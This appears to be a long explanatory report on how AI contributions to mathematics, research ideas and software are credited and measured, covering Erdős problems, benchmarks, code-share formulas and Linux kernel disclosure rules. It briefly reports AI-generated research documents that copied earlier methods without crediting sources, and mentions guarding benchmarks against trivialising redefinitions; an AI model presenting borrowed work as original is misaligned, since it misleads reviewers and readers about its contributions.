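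The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet assigned credit to anyone. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's, said the problem had "apparently been settled" and described the institute's evaluation process as "deliberately unhurried". Its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* allow it to consider a solution only after publication in a qualifying outlet and a wait of at least two years. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

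The prize rules also address credit for earlier work, which the scales do not. A Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the clause on solutions that depend crucially on previously published insights. The institute may mention such work in the prize citation or recommend that its author share the award. theHigherGeometer suggests giving the prize to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, reasoning that their research programme led to the success and that an AI cannot receive it. This is one commentator's suggestion, and mathematicians will need time to work out how much the proof relies on earlier research. Tian and Narayanan deliberately leave out such questions because they want to describe how a result came about, not divide the credit. The correct codes would be F-0, S-2 and A-3 whether the agents invented the method or completed someone else's.

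In December, after the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledged that the institute's rules date from a time when formal verification was far less developed. The institute is keeping the principles behind those rules, which require a proof to be correct and to gain the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. A Lean proof establishes correctness, but people still have to work through the argument to understand it, and in doing so they may also find out which of its ideas were new.

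## Novelty: new results, rediscoveries and literature searches

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". GPT-5 had only located existing papers that contained the solutions. The ten problems were listed as open on a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects Paul Erdős's questions. Bloom objected publicly, and Weil deleted the post. Seven months later, when an OpenAI model did settle a famous Erdős problem, eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* cited the episode as a reason for caution.

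Weil's wording was ambiguous, since finding a solution can mean working it out or looking it up. The label "open" added to the confusion because, on Bloom's site, it roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution without success. A problem can therefore stop being open when somebody solves it or when somebody finds a solution that was already published.

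### What a literature search contributes

A forgotten proof can be hard to find because its author may have used different terminology or may not have known that the result answered a question by Erdős. Google's Gemini, for example, found an offhand remark in a 1981 paper that settled Erdős problem 1089, which the paper's author had apparently not noticed. A search like this saves other people from spending months on a solved problem. It can also lead to new mathematics. At least one mathematician has proved something he was stuck on after an AI pointed him to the right published result.

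In that last case, the search was a substantive contribution to the new proof but not to the older result, whose author had supplied the idea and the argument long before. In October 2025, GPT-5 changed only what people knew about the literature on ten problems.

The distinction also affects what to expect from the system next. An AI that is very good at searching will help with any problem that somebody has already solved, but its skill at searching is weak evidence that it can solve unsolved problems.

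### The register of AI work on Erdős problems

The mathematician Terence Tao set up a community wiki to keep track of what AI systems have done on Erdős problems. It separates the following kinds of contribution:

| Category | What the AI did |
|---|---|
| Standalone | Produced a solution, and nobody has found a comparable one in the literature |
| Alongside literature | Produced a solution, but the literature turned out to contain a comparable one |
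| Building on literature | Extended or adapted a published argument |
| Collaboration | Worked towards a solution together with humans |
| Search | Found an existing solution or partial result |
| Formalization | Translated a proof into the language of a proof assistant |
| Rewriting | Produced a new write-up of an existing argument |

Weil announced as standalone something the register would list as a literature search. Work in the last two categories can also take a lot of effort without producing a new theorem. Jiang and colleagues mention the formal proofs of the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, which took experts substantial effort even though both theorems had already been proved.

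An entry can move from "standalone" to "alongside literature" without any change in what the AI did. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved Erdős problem 281, and a reader then noticed that two much older theorems together already gave the answer. The AI's proof was different and still correct, but the result no longer counted as new. If the model worked it out independently, the discovery is little evidence against its ability. A "standalone" label is therefore always provisional, and it is more likely to change for an obscure problem than for a famous one.

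The wiki's editors warn readers not to treat the entries as a score. Erdős problems range from some of the hardest in mathematics to many that hardly anyone has tried, and it can be difficult to tell in advance which is which. Bloom has made the same complaint about his own list, and he and Adamczewski write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure, forgotten until the website popularised them, and solvable by straightforward changes to well-known techniques.

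They make an exception for a few famous problems, above all the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 conjecture on the problem. Quanta Magazine calls the result the first historically significant proof by an AI model and notes that it used ideas from a distant area. Human mathematicians substantially improved it within weeks.

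People also announce successes far more often than failures, which skews the record. Some Erdős problems are misstated, either because he left out a condition he took for granted or because the wording changed on its way to the website. A misstated problem may have a trivial answer that he would not have accepted.

Ambiguous wording can considerably reduce the number of problems counted as solved. Adamczewski and Bloom describe how Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved, so the result could be reported as nine, seven or four. Problem 741, for instance, asks about the "density" of a set of numbers without saying which definition of density applies. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under a second, and it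 is still open under a third.

### How many problems did the AI try?

Google DeepMind ran its proof-writing system Aletheia on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Human experts graded 200 of the promising-looking answers and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had evidently meant.

Of the 13 problems, eight already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia had found some of these solutions itself, and for the rest it had written its own proof before people found the earlier one. The other five answers seemed to be new, which is 0.7% of the 700 problems. The correct count may be four, since Feng and colleagues credit Aletheia with only four autonomous answers. They list an answer to Erdős-935 as already known, which probably accounts for the difference.

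The team concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. The eight known solutions also suggest, as a rule of thumb for this part of mathematics, that a correct and relevant AI answer to a listed problem is probably not new.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was far larger and contained much more important mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given to an unreleased model. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, leaving 719. It grouped the papers into 372 families, each covering one problem or a set of closely related results.

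The success rate is about 9% if one divides families by problems, which is a better measure than dividing papers by problems (18%). According to OpenAI, 63% of the families solve their problem completely and another 27% solve special cases. Counting only the roughly 234 complete solutions gives a success rate of 6%.

The number of papers also depends on how the model divided up its results. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, lists 50 papers in 37 families in combinatorics, but 65 papers in only 26 families in logic, quantum computing and some other fields. The families are not fully independent either. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which shows that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release.

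Reports of the release often said that 42% of it had been checked in Lean. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), that figure comes from 300 formalised results out of 719 manuscripts, so it is a share of the manuscripts, not of the 372 problems.

Rediscovery is hardly a concern for the famous problems in the release. The release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which optimisation problems are hard even to approximate, and specialists would have noticed an earlier proof. The risk is greater for the less prominent problems among the 4,000, for the same reason as in the Aletheia sweep.

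Estimates of the computing time or money spent per result should also count failed attempts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing power for the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive mode for ordinary users, but that average covers only successes. The model attempted nearly 11 problems for every family it produced, so if the failures took as long as the successes, each family took about 32 hours. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had put the cost of finding solutions to ten problems at about $2,000 in total, or $200 a problem, which apparently leaves out any problems that the model tried and failed to solve.

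### A fixed set of problems

Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, to avoid most of these difficulties. They quote Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not", and describe the result as "a numerator without a denominator". The benchmark therefore uses a list of problems set in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, including only those whose solution a human could publish in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time and no human guidance.

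The model has to write a proof or disproof in Lean. It has no internet access but does have an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers, so the benchmark excludes help from people but not from the literature. A separate checker makes sure that the model has proved exactly the statement it was given, which prevents tricks such as redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures (3%). Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) resolved none. GPT-6 Astra also resolved a third conjecture during the official run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because its true cost, $405, was over the limit.

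That third problem, from 1931, is probably the oldest question Erdős left unsolved. It asks how small *N* can be if *n* different whole numbers, none larger than *N*, are chosen so that no two subsets have the same sum. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, meet this condition and give *N* = 2ⁿ⁻¹. People had found sets with a slightly smaller *N*, but Erdős conjectured that *N* could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that it can, however small the fraction. One of the most significant results of the exercise therefore doesn't count toward the model's score.

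Further attempts with larger budgets brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five of the 68 conjectures. Together with the official run, they cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture resolved. The official run alone cost about $20,000 and resolved two, or about $10,000 each. The two successful attempts in that run cost only $218 and $247, close to OpenAI's $200, and most of the difference was spent on attempts that failed.

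According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems (25%) had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's October release. This percentage measures how quickly the problems are being solved, from any source and with any method or budget, and isn't a score for any one model.

| Effort | What counts as a success | Successes | Attempted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 700 | 1.9% |
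| Aletheia | The same, and seemingly new | 5 | 700 | 0.7% |
| OpenAI's October release | Family of results | 372 | about 4,000 | 9% |
| OpenAI's October release | Complete solution | about 234 | about 4,000 | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's benchmark | Resolved in one attempt for up to $300 | 2 | 68 | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's benchmark | Resolved in any attempt | 5 | 68 | 7% |

These rates can't be used to rank the systems, because the problems differ so much in difficulty. Aletheia's list was mostly the long tail, which Bloom deliberately left out of his set. His set also has a small counting problem, because it includes three conjectures that give different answers to the same question. They say that the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart match is five, six and seven respectively. At most one can be true, so a proof of any one would settle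 all three. OpenAI's October release contains a proof that five colours are not enough, which disproves only the first.

### Research ideas outside mathematics

In most other fields, researchers have no list of open problems to check against and judge novelty largely by asking specialists. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran an early large test of this kind in natural language processing. They paid 49 specialists to write one research idea each, and had a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write ideas on the same seven topics. All the ideas followed one template, and a language model evened out the style so that reviewers could not easily tell who wrote what. 79 specialists, 24 of whom had also written ideas, reviewed the ideas blind, and nobody reviewed their own.

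The human ideas averaged 4.84 on a ten-point scale for novelty, and the AI's averaged 5.64. When Si picked the best of the AI's ideas by hand, the average was 5.81. Both differences from the human average were statistically significant. The AI's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the humans. Most of them had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they rated it as middling by their own standards. The AI system generated 4,000 ideas for each topic and kept the ones it ranked highest. Only about 200 of each 4,000 were distinct, and the rest were near-duplicates. This repetition is surprising, given that specialists had rated the system's ideas as more original than the human ones.

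In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether AI ideas kept their advantage once they were carried out. They randomly assigned ideas to 43 specialists, who each spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a four-page paper. In new blind reviews, scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. With only 43 projects, that reversal is less certain than the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores.

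The novelty scores fell even though the ideas were about as new as before. Running an experiment does not change the earlier literature, and the specialists had instructions not to change the ideas substantially. The first reviewers had probably given credit for proposals that sounded unusual, and the second group could see what the proposals amounted to in practice. If so, the 2024 scores measured apparent novelty at least as much as actual novelty.

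In *All That Glitters Is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 specialists 50 AI-generated research documents and asked them to search for earlier work that the documents had copied. The specialists judged that 24% either restated an existing paper's method step by step or borrowed heavily from existing work. Gupta and Pruthi confirmed these cases with the researchers who wrote the original papers. Another 32% overlapped partly with earlier research. The documents did not credit their sources, and automatic plagiarism detectors were poor at catching the copying because it was in the ideas, not the wording.

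The 24% shows how much reviewers' instructions matter. A reviewer asked to score a proposal from 1 to 10 will mostly rely on memory, whereas these specialists assumed that a source might exist and looked for it. The figure doesn't show that AI is worse than people, because some human proposals would also fail such a search.

### AI-written papers under peer review

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, has built systems meant to carry out the whole research process, from the idea to the finished manuscript. The first version of its AI Scientist checked its ideas for novelty by searching a database of papers. When Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested it in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, it classified well-established techniques as new, including micro-batching, a standard way of splitting training data into smaller pieces. Five of the 12 experiments it proposed also failed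 because of coding errors.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Sakana sent three AI-written papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that a few of the 43 submissions might come from an AI, but not which. One of the three papers, which reported that a method for training neural networks had not worked as hoped, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Those scores would have been high enough for acceptance, but Sakana withdrew the paper, as agreed beforehand. The other two scored too low to be accepted.

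People at Sakana had chosen which manuscripts to submit, so one in three overstates how often the system produced an acceptable paper. The workshop was also less selective than the main conference, and Sakana's team judged that none of the papers met the main conference's standard. Soon afterwards, the company Intology reported that ACL, a leading NLP conference, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the 2025 main proceedings.

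Acceptance is only indirect evidence of novelty. Reviewers of a workshop paper have a few hours at most, and they also weigh clarity and soundness. The second round of First Proof, which used solved but unpublished problems, had a more thorough procedure. Adamczewski and Bloom report that thirty experts refereed 39 AI-written solutions, with two or three referees per solution, without knowing which system had written them. The referees assessed novelty and the accuracy of citations as well as correctness. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed. The organisers' unpublished proofs were new to the AI systems, but finding another proof of a result that has already been proved is not quite the same as finding a new result.

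### What would show that a result is new?

Lean checks each step of a proof but does not compare the theorem with the literature, most of which nobody has translated into Lean. It will therefore accept Euclid's ancient proof that there are infinitely many primes. Jiang and colleagues point out that the check also does not establish that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

The evidence of novelty in Epoch AI's benchmark comes from Bloom, who knew the problems' history and could reasonably say in August 2026 that nobody had published a solution. Lean then verified the solutions. As far as developers had disclosed, the models Epoch AI had evaluated by late October had training data that ended no later than June, so they could not have learned a complete solution that appeared after August. The same argument will not work for later models on conjectures that already have published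 solutions.

A result that is new in this sense can still use old ideas. The clearest example is the most celebrated paper of OpenAI's October release, about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, still open when the paper appeared, says that all the interesting zeros lie on a single line. The model proved a weaker statement, which rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip around that line. Mathematicians had never excluded more than a sliver. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026).

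Leech and colleagues nevertheless question whether its methods are original. The paper introduces a new sieve, a technique for filtering whole numbers, but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. That need not count against it, since many admired human proofs combine known methods in new ways. The AI certainly proved something new, but whether it had a new idea is for experts to judge.

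An AI system can also find a new proof of a known theorem. Jiang and colleagues mention GPT-f, an early system whose developers reported that a library of formal mathematics had accepted 23 of its proofs because they were shorter than the existing ones.

Experts need time to judge whether an AI's proof contains new ideas. GPT-6 Astra disproved one of Bloom's conjectures in all six attempts, and after a first look Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments. This makes it less likely that the model was repeating one forgotten paper, although all three arguments could still rely on familiar techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom are confident that the proofs are correct because Lean accepted them, but say that mathematicians have not yet properly "digested" them. For the 1931 problem, Bloom has already recast the AI's argument in terms of lattices (regular grids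 of points), which he finds more natural. Recasting a proof in this way makes it easier for specialists to recognise familiar ideas.

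## Code: what the share written by AI measures

Software companies mostly report AI's contribution by volume, usually as the AI code share, the fraction of their code that they attribute to an AI. Few people ask whether the code is new, as mathematicians ask about an AI's proof, since most programs do familiar things in a new setting. Each company chooses what to count, and the choice can change the share by tens of percentage points.

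### Choosing what to count

Companies can count AI-written code in characters, lines or pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that colleagues can review before they are merged into the shared code. Companies also count at different times. Sourcegraph's *Percentage of code written (PCW) by Cody* describes counting new code as it enters a developer's editor. Other companies wait for the commit, when the developer saves a set of changes to the project's history, or for the merge. An early count includes code that the developer deletes a minute later.

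Google's formula dates from June 2024, when most AI help with code was autocomplete. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, define the share as

accepted AI characters / (typed characters + accepted AI characters).

Pasted text counts on neither side. By this formula, AI supplied 50% of the characters.

Cognition's *Percentage of Code Written* gives a different formula for the company's coding tool, Windsurf:

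100 × *W* / (*W* + *D*).

Here *W* is the number of new bytes (one per ordinary character) that came from accepted AI output, and *D* is the number that the developer typed. Windsurf counts both when the developer commits the code, so AI code deleted before then isn't counted, and the developer's edits to AI code count toward *D*. Codeium's *The Art of Analytics*, which predates the name Windsurf, describes a stricter rule. If a developer accepts five lines and then changes or deletes three of them, only the other two count as AI-written.

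Anthropic offers its business customers a dashboard for Claude Code, its coding agent. The dashboard compares the lines in each merged pull request with what Claude wrote in sessions from 21 days before the merge to two days after it. It doesn't attribute code to Claude if developers have changed it by more than 20%, and it ignores blank lines, lone brackets and files that other programs generate. It also shows the percentage of pull requests that contain at least one line from Claude.

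A small example shows how these rules differ. Suppose an AI inserts ten lines of 40 characters each and a developer accepts them all. She then deletes four of the lines, replaces four characters in each of two others, and types four new lines of the same length. Finally, she merges the resulting ten lines.

| Rule | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Google: characters, on acceptance | 400 / (400 + 168) | 70% |
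| Windsurf: bytes, at the commit | 232 / (232 + 168) | 58% |
| Codeium: unmodified lines, at the commit | 4 / 10 | 40% |
| Anthropic's dashboard: lines, at the merge | 6 / 10 | 60% |
| Anthropic's dashboard: pull requests with any AI line | 1 / 1 | 100% |

The eight characters she replaced may have been the bug that stopped the program from working. If so, the replacement was probably the most valuable thing she typed, but it lowers the Windsurf share by only two points.

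A company's own figures can be hard to compare because they may measure different things. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that the share rose from 25% in 2024. Google's engineers published a figure of 50% that same year, presumably using a different measure. Windsurf's numbers changed in June 2025, when it began to count its agent's work as well as autocomplete. Before the change, most customers had shares between 30% and 50%. Cognition now tells them to expect more than 85%, and reports 94% for its own staff.

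### The 90% forecast

Dario Amodei forecast in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but he didn't say which code he meant or what unit he was using to measure it. He said in the same interview that programmers would still have to specify what the program was for and make the overall design decisions. The forecast was therefore mostly about who would carry out the work.

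In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all code at the company, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly. That month, Ryan Greenblatt examined the claim in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He concluded that only a minority of teams had reached 90% of merged lines, and that the company average was around 50%. The share was probably closer to 90% if one also counted every script that was useful once and never merged.

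Greenblatt based these numbers on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees, so they are informed estimates rather than measurements. His preference for merged code seems right, because most people think of merged code when they hear how much code an engineer has written. He guessed that the forecast would come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, between December 2025 and June 2026.

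Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives a more precise figure. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025.

| When | What the figure covers | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | "Code written at Anthropic", according to Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" |
| October 2025 | Merged lines, according to Greenblatt | About 50% |
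| October 2025 | All code that was of any use, according to Greenblatt | Probably nearer 90% |
| May 2026 | Merged lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude | More than 80% |
| May 2026 | Code including scripts and experiments, according to Anthropic's leaders | 90% or more |

In a footnote, Anthropic gives two reasons why the 80% is conservative. Its system for attributing lines has gaps, and the lines not attributed to Claude include some that were generated automatically by programs rather than written by people. To take an invented example, if Claude wrote 82 of every 100 merged lines, a program generated ten and people typed eight, Claude's share would be 82% of all the lines but 91% of those written by either Claude or a person. Whether Amodei's forecast had come true by May 2026, 14 months after he made it, could depend on whether Anthropic includes automatically generated files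 in the total.

Anthropic doesn't explain in its report how it counts a line that Claude wrote and an engineer then changed. The rules for the customer dashboard might apply, but Anthropic doesn't say so.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also reports that its engineers produce eight times as much code as they used to, and gives two baselines. It first says that the average engineer ships eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, and later that the typical engineer in the second quarter of 2026 merges eight times as much per day as in 2024.

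These two statements can't both be exactly right if output rose much in 2025, when the report says it began to rise. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day from 2021 to 2024 and 200 a day in 2025. The five-year average is 120, and eight times that is 960 lines, or 9.6 times the 2024 level. The discrepancy may come from rounding or loose wording. It doesn't change the general picture, but it matters to anyone plotting the figure.

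For every 100 lines of code merged in 2024, nearly all of them typed by people, 800 were merged in the second quarter of 2026, and Claude wrote at least 640 of those. At most 100 of Claude's lines can have replaced lines that people used to write, so at least 540 are additional. The 80% share alone doesn't show this, because it would be the same if total output had stayed at 100 lines and people had typed only 20 of them.

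The same arithmetic leaves up to 160 lines that Anthropic did not attribute to Claude, which is more than its engineers merged in total in 2024. The engineers are unlikely to be writing more code by hand than before, and one employee said in the report that they hadn't written any themselves for about five months. Much of the unattributed code is probably automatic output, or Claude's work that the attribution system missed, which supports Anthropic's claim that 80% is a low estimate. The calculation is rough because it combines a figure for a typical engineer with one for the whole company.

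Anthropic warns that lines of code measure "quantity over quality" and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Its researchers' own estimates of their gain were about half as large. Greenblatt had explained in October that such a gap could arise because people can use AI to produce a lot of code that is worth very little, which raises the AI's share of the code much more than the value of their output.

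### Dictating to an old model

Suppose an engineer dictates a program, line by line, to a language model from several years ago, which types exactly what she tells it to. The AI code share is 100% under every rule in the table above, even though she made all the decisions and the model helped her only if she has trouble typing.

In the opposite case, an AI invents the algorithm in a chat window and the programmer types it into her editor herself. The formulas of Google and Windsurf would then put the AI's share at zero. If she pastes the code instead, it may not count toward either her share or the AI's.

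A high AI share of code can come mostly from routine work. Cognition acknowledges that AI is much more likely to write boilerplate, the standard code that surrounds a program's core logic, and that there is often 10 to 100 times as much boilerplate as core logic. An AI that wrote all the boilerplate and none of the logic would have written between 91% and 99% of the code. Windsurf's figure of 94% for its own staff is in that range, so it doesn't by itself rule out that people wrote all the difficult code.

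Greenblatt still thinks the share of merged lines is worth tracking, because it has some predictive value and is much easier to measure than how much AI speeds people up. This is reasonable, since engineers tend to hand over more work when an AI's code needs less correction. If the counting rule stays fixed, a rising share suggests that they find the AI usable for more of their work. A rise from the low single digits to over 80% in 15 months would be hard to explain if engineers were working much as before. The signal is weaker at a company that sells the AI, because its staff may use the product as much as possible to test it.

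The share also becomes harder to interpret as it approaches 100%. A rise from 90% to 95% halves the proportion of code written by people, though the change looks small. At this level, the part people write is more informative, particularly if someone examines what it contains.

Cognition makes a similarly limited claim for its metric. It expects a rise in the share within one organisation to mean that the tool has become more useful there, but warns that two organisations with the same share may not benefit equally.

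### Would a maintainer merge it?

The share of AI suggestions that people accept is a stricter test than the volume of code AI produces, though how strict depends on what they are accepting. Google's engineers accepted 37% of the suggestions that stayed on their screens for more than three-quarters of a second. But an engineer can accept a suggestion with a keypress and later delete it, and Cognition notes that a vendor can raise the acceptance rate by offering shorter suggestions or only the safest ones.

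Merging requires more, because somebody has to want the code in the project. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used this standard to check the results of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. For each problem, an AI writes a patch, or proposed code change, and an automated grader runs tests to see whether it works.

METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI patches. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 problems in three projects. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written it.

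The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%. For example, a model whose patches the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the automated tests. The models' benchmark scores fell by 24 percentage points on average when METR counted only patches the maintainers would merge, or by 35 points without the adjustment. Some rejected patches were verbose or did not follow the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or did not fix the original problem.

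The comparison gave each model a single attempt, which disadvantaged the models because human contributors usually revise their work after comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches. However, the maintainers had instructions to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. The problems were also small, with the original human patches changing about 17 lines on average.

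All five models are now more than a year old, and current ones may well do better. The tracking site Amplifying reports that people merged 91.4% of about 10.6 million public pull requests marked as Claude's over eight weeks in autumn 2026. That figure isn't comparable with METR's, because people choose which of Claude's patches to submit, and many probably merge them into their own projects without anyone else reading them. METR's maintainers judged patches screened only by automated tests.

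Acceptance also doesn't show who had the idea. In SWE-bench, a human had already noticed and described each bug before any model worked on it.

### After the merge

Windsurf doesn't track code after the commit, so the AI still gets credit for merged lines that developers later delete. Cognition believes this happens to some extent, and has only anecdotal reports that it is rare. A survival rate, such as the proportion of merged lines still in use after six months, would be a better measure. It would need to be compared with the rate for human code, because people replace their own lines too.

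Even a survival rate would not measure the value of deleting code. An agent that removes 500 useless lines may improve a program considerably, but it adds nothing to the numerator of any of these fractions.

The share of code written by AI also leaves out the time people spend reviewing code. Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck as its engineers produced more code. An automated reviewer based on Claude now reads every proposed change before it is merged. In a test on old changes, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

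The evidence on review in open-source projects comes mostly from individual accounts, which conflict. *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the reviewer blamed the large number of poor AI patches. *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Torvalds, who created Linux, credited AI fixes with most of the progress in a recent version. Both can be right, since a large volume of patches can contain many good fixes and still exhaust the people who sort them.

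### Agent-workdays

OpenAI has published a figure for the volume of labour rather than code. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an agent's running time) for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents together ran for fewer hours than the people worked.

The figure of 3.1 measures how long agents run, so it does not mean that agents did three-quarters of the research. Three agents that each run for eight hours add three agent-workdays, and so does one agent that runs for 24 hours. If a new model finished the same jobs in half the time and researchers gave it nothing else to do, the figure would fall to 1.55, although the agents had contributed just as much.

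Heavy users probably account for much of the total. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

OpenAI expects research to speed up less than its measures of activity suggest. As agents take over some tasks, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of people's time and limit the overall pace. Computing power is another limit, and its growth complicates the statistics. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the computing power available to run them had also grown. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

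OpenAI reports that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced, which is some evidence of this division of labour. But this also measures volume, and since a plan can be short, the agents may have contributed more to the planning than that fraction suggests.

### How the Linux kernel records AI help

The kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has thousands of contributors. Most open-source projects ban or heavily restrict AI contributions, according to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026). The kernel's maintainers allow them, and have tried to record separately who is responsible for a patch and whether an AI helped write it.

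Each Linux kernel patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the submitter certifies that they have the right to contribute the code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line. A human must review all the AI's code, add the line, and take full responsibility for the contribution. Medical journals reached much the same position on authorship.

The record of AI help has been less successful. At a meeting in late 2025, maintainers agreed that contributors should disclose their tools, according to *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS). The Linux kernel documentation for version 7.0 then called for an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and model. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* shortened this to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model) in July, on the grounds that naming models gave their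 makers free advertising and added little or no useful information. Jeff Layton proposed dropping the requirement because not everybody followed it and it wasn't clear why the project wanted the data.

In the discussion on the kernel's mailing list, David Hildenbrand complained that he could not tell whether an AI had helped when a patch had no tag, or how it had helped when there was one. Another developer asked how much assistance should require a tag, since an AI might write a whole patch in one go or give much lighter help. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested listing the kinds of help, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]", where "codegen" means writing the code. This would at least distinguish a patch that an AI designed from one for which it only wrote tests.

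In October, Sasha Levin proposed removing the tag, and several prominent maintainers supported him. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the version then in preparation carried the tag, while developers believed that AI use was much wider. Some contributors had not heard of the rule, and others deliberately left the tag out. Torvalds argued in the same discussion that developers should understand their code, whatever tools they use to write it. The kernel's guidance on AI no longer has a section on attribution.

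Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, according to a report from the Linux news site LWN quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). They suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, rather than in the permanent record of changes. Unlike a tag, a cover letter has room to explain what the AI did. LPAR objects that if serious defects appear later, it will be hard to tell whether AI code caused them.

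That is a loss, but a smaller one than it seems, because a missing tag was never good evidence that a human had written the code. Anyone who calculated the kernel's AI code share from the tags would have got about 10% of commits, and could not have known how far below the true figure that was.

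## Uplift: what would have been done without the AI

Even if the kernel's maintainers knew exactly which patches an AI had written, they would not know how much it had helped, because the people using it might have written similar patches without it in about the same time. Uplift depends on what those people would have achieved without the AI, which researchers have to estimate because nobody can observe it directly.

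A large share of AI-written code does not establish uplift. If an engineer dictates her program to an old language model, the model writes 100% of the code, but she gains almost nothing. In a 2025 Redwood Research post on Anthropic's code, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code.

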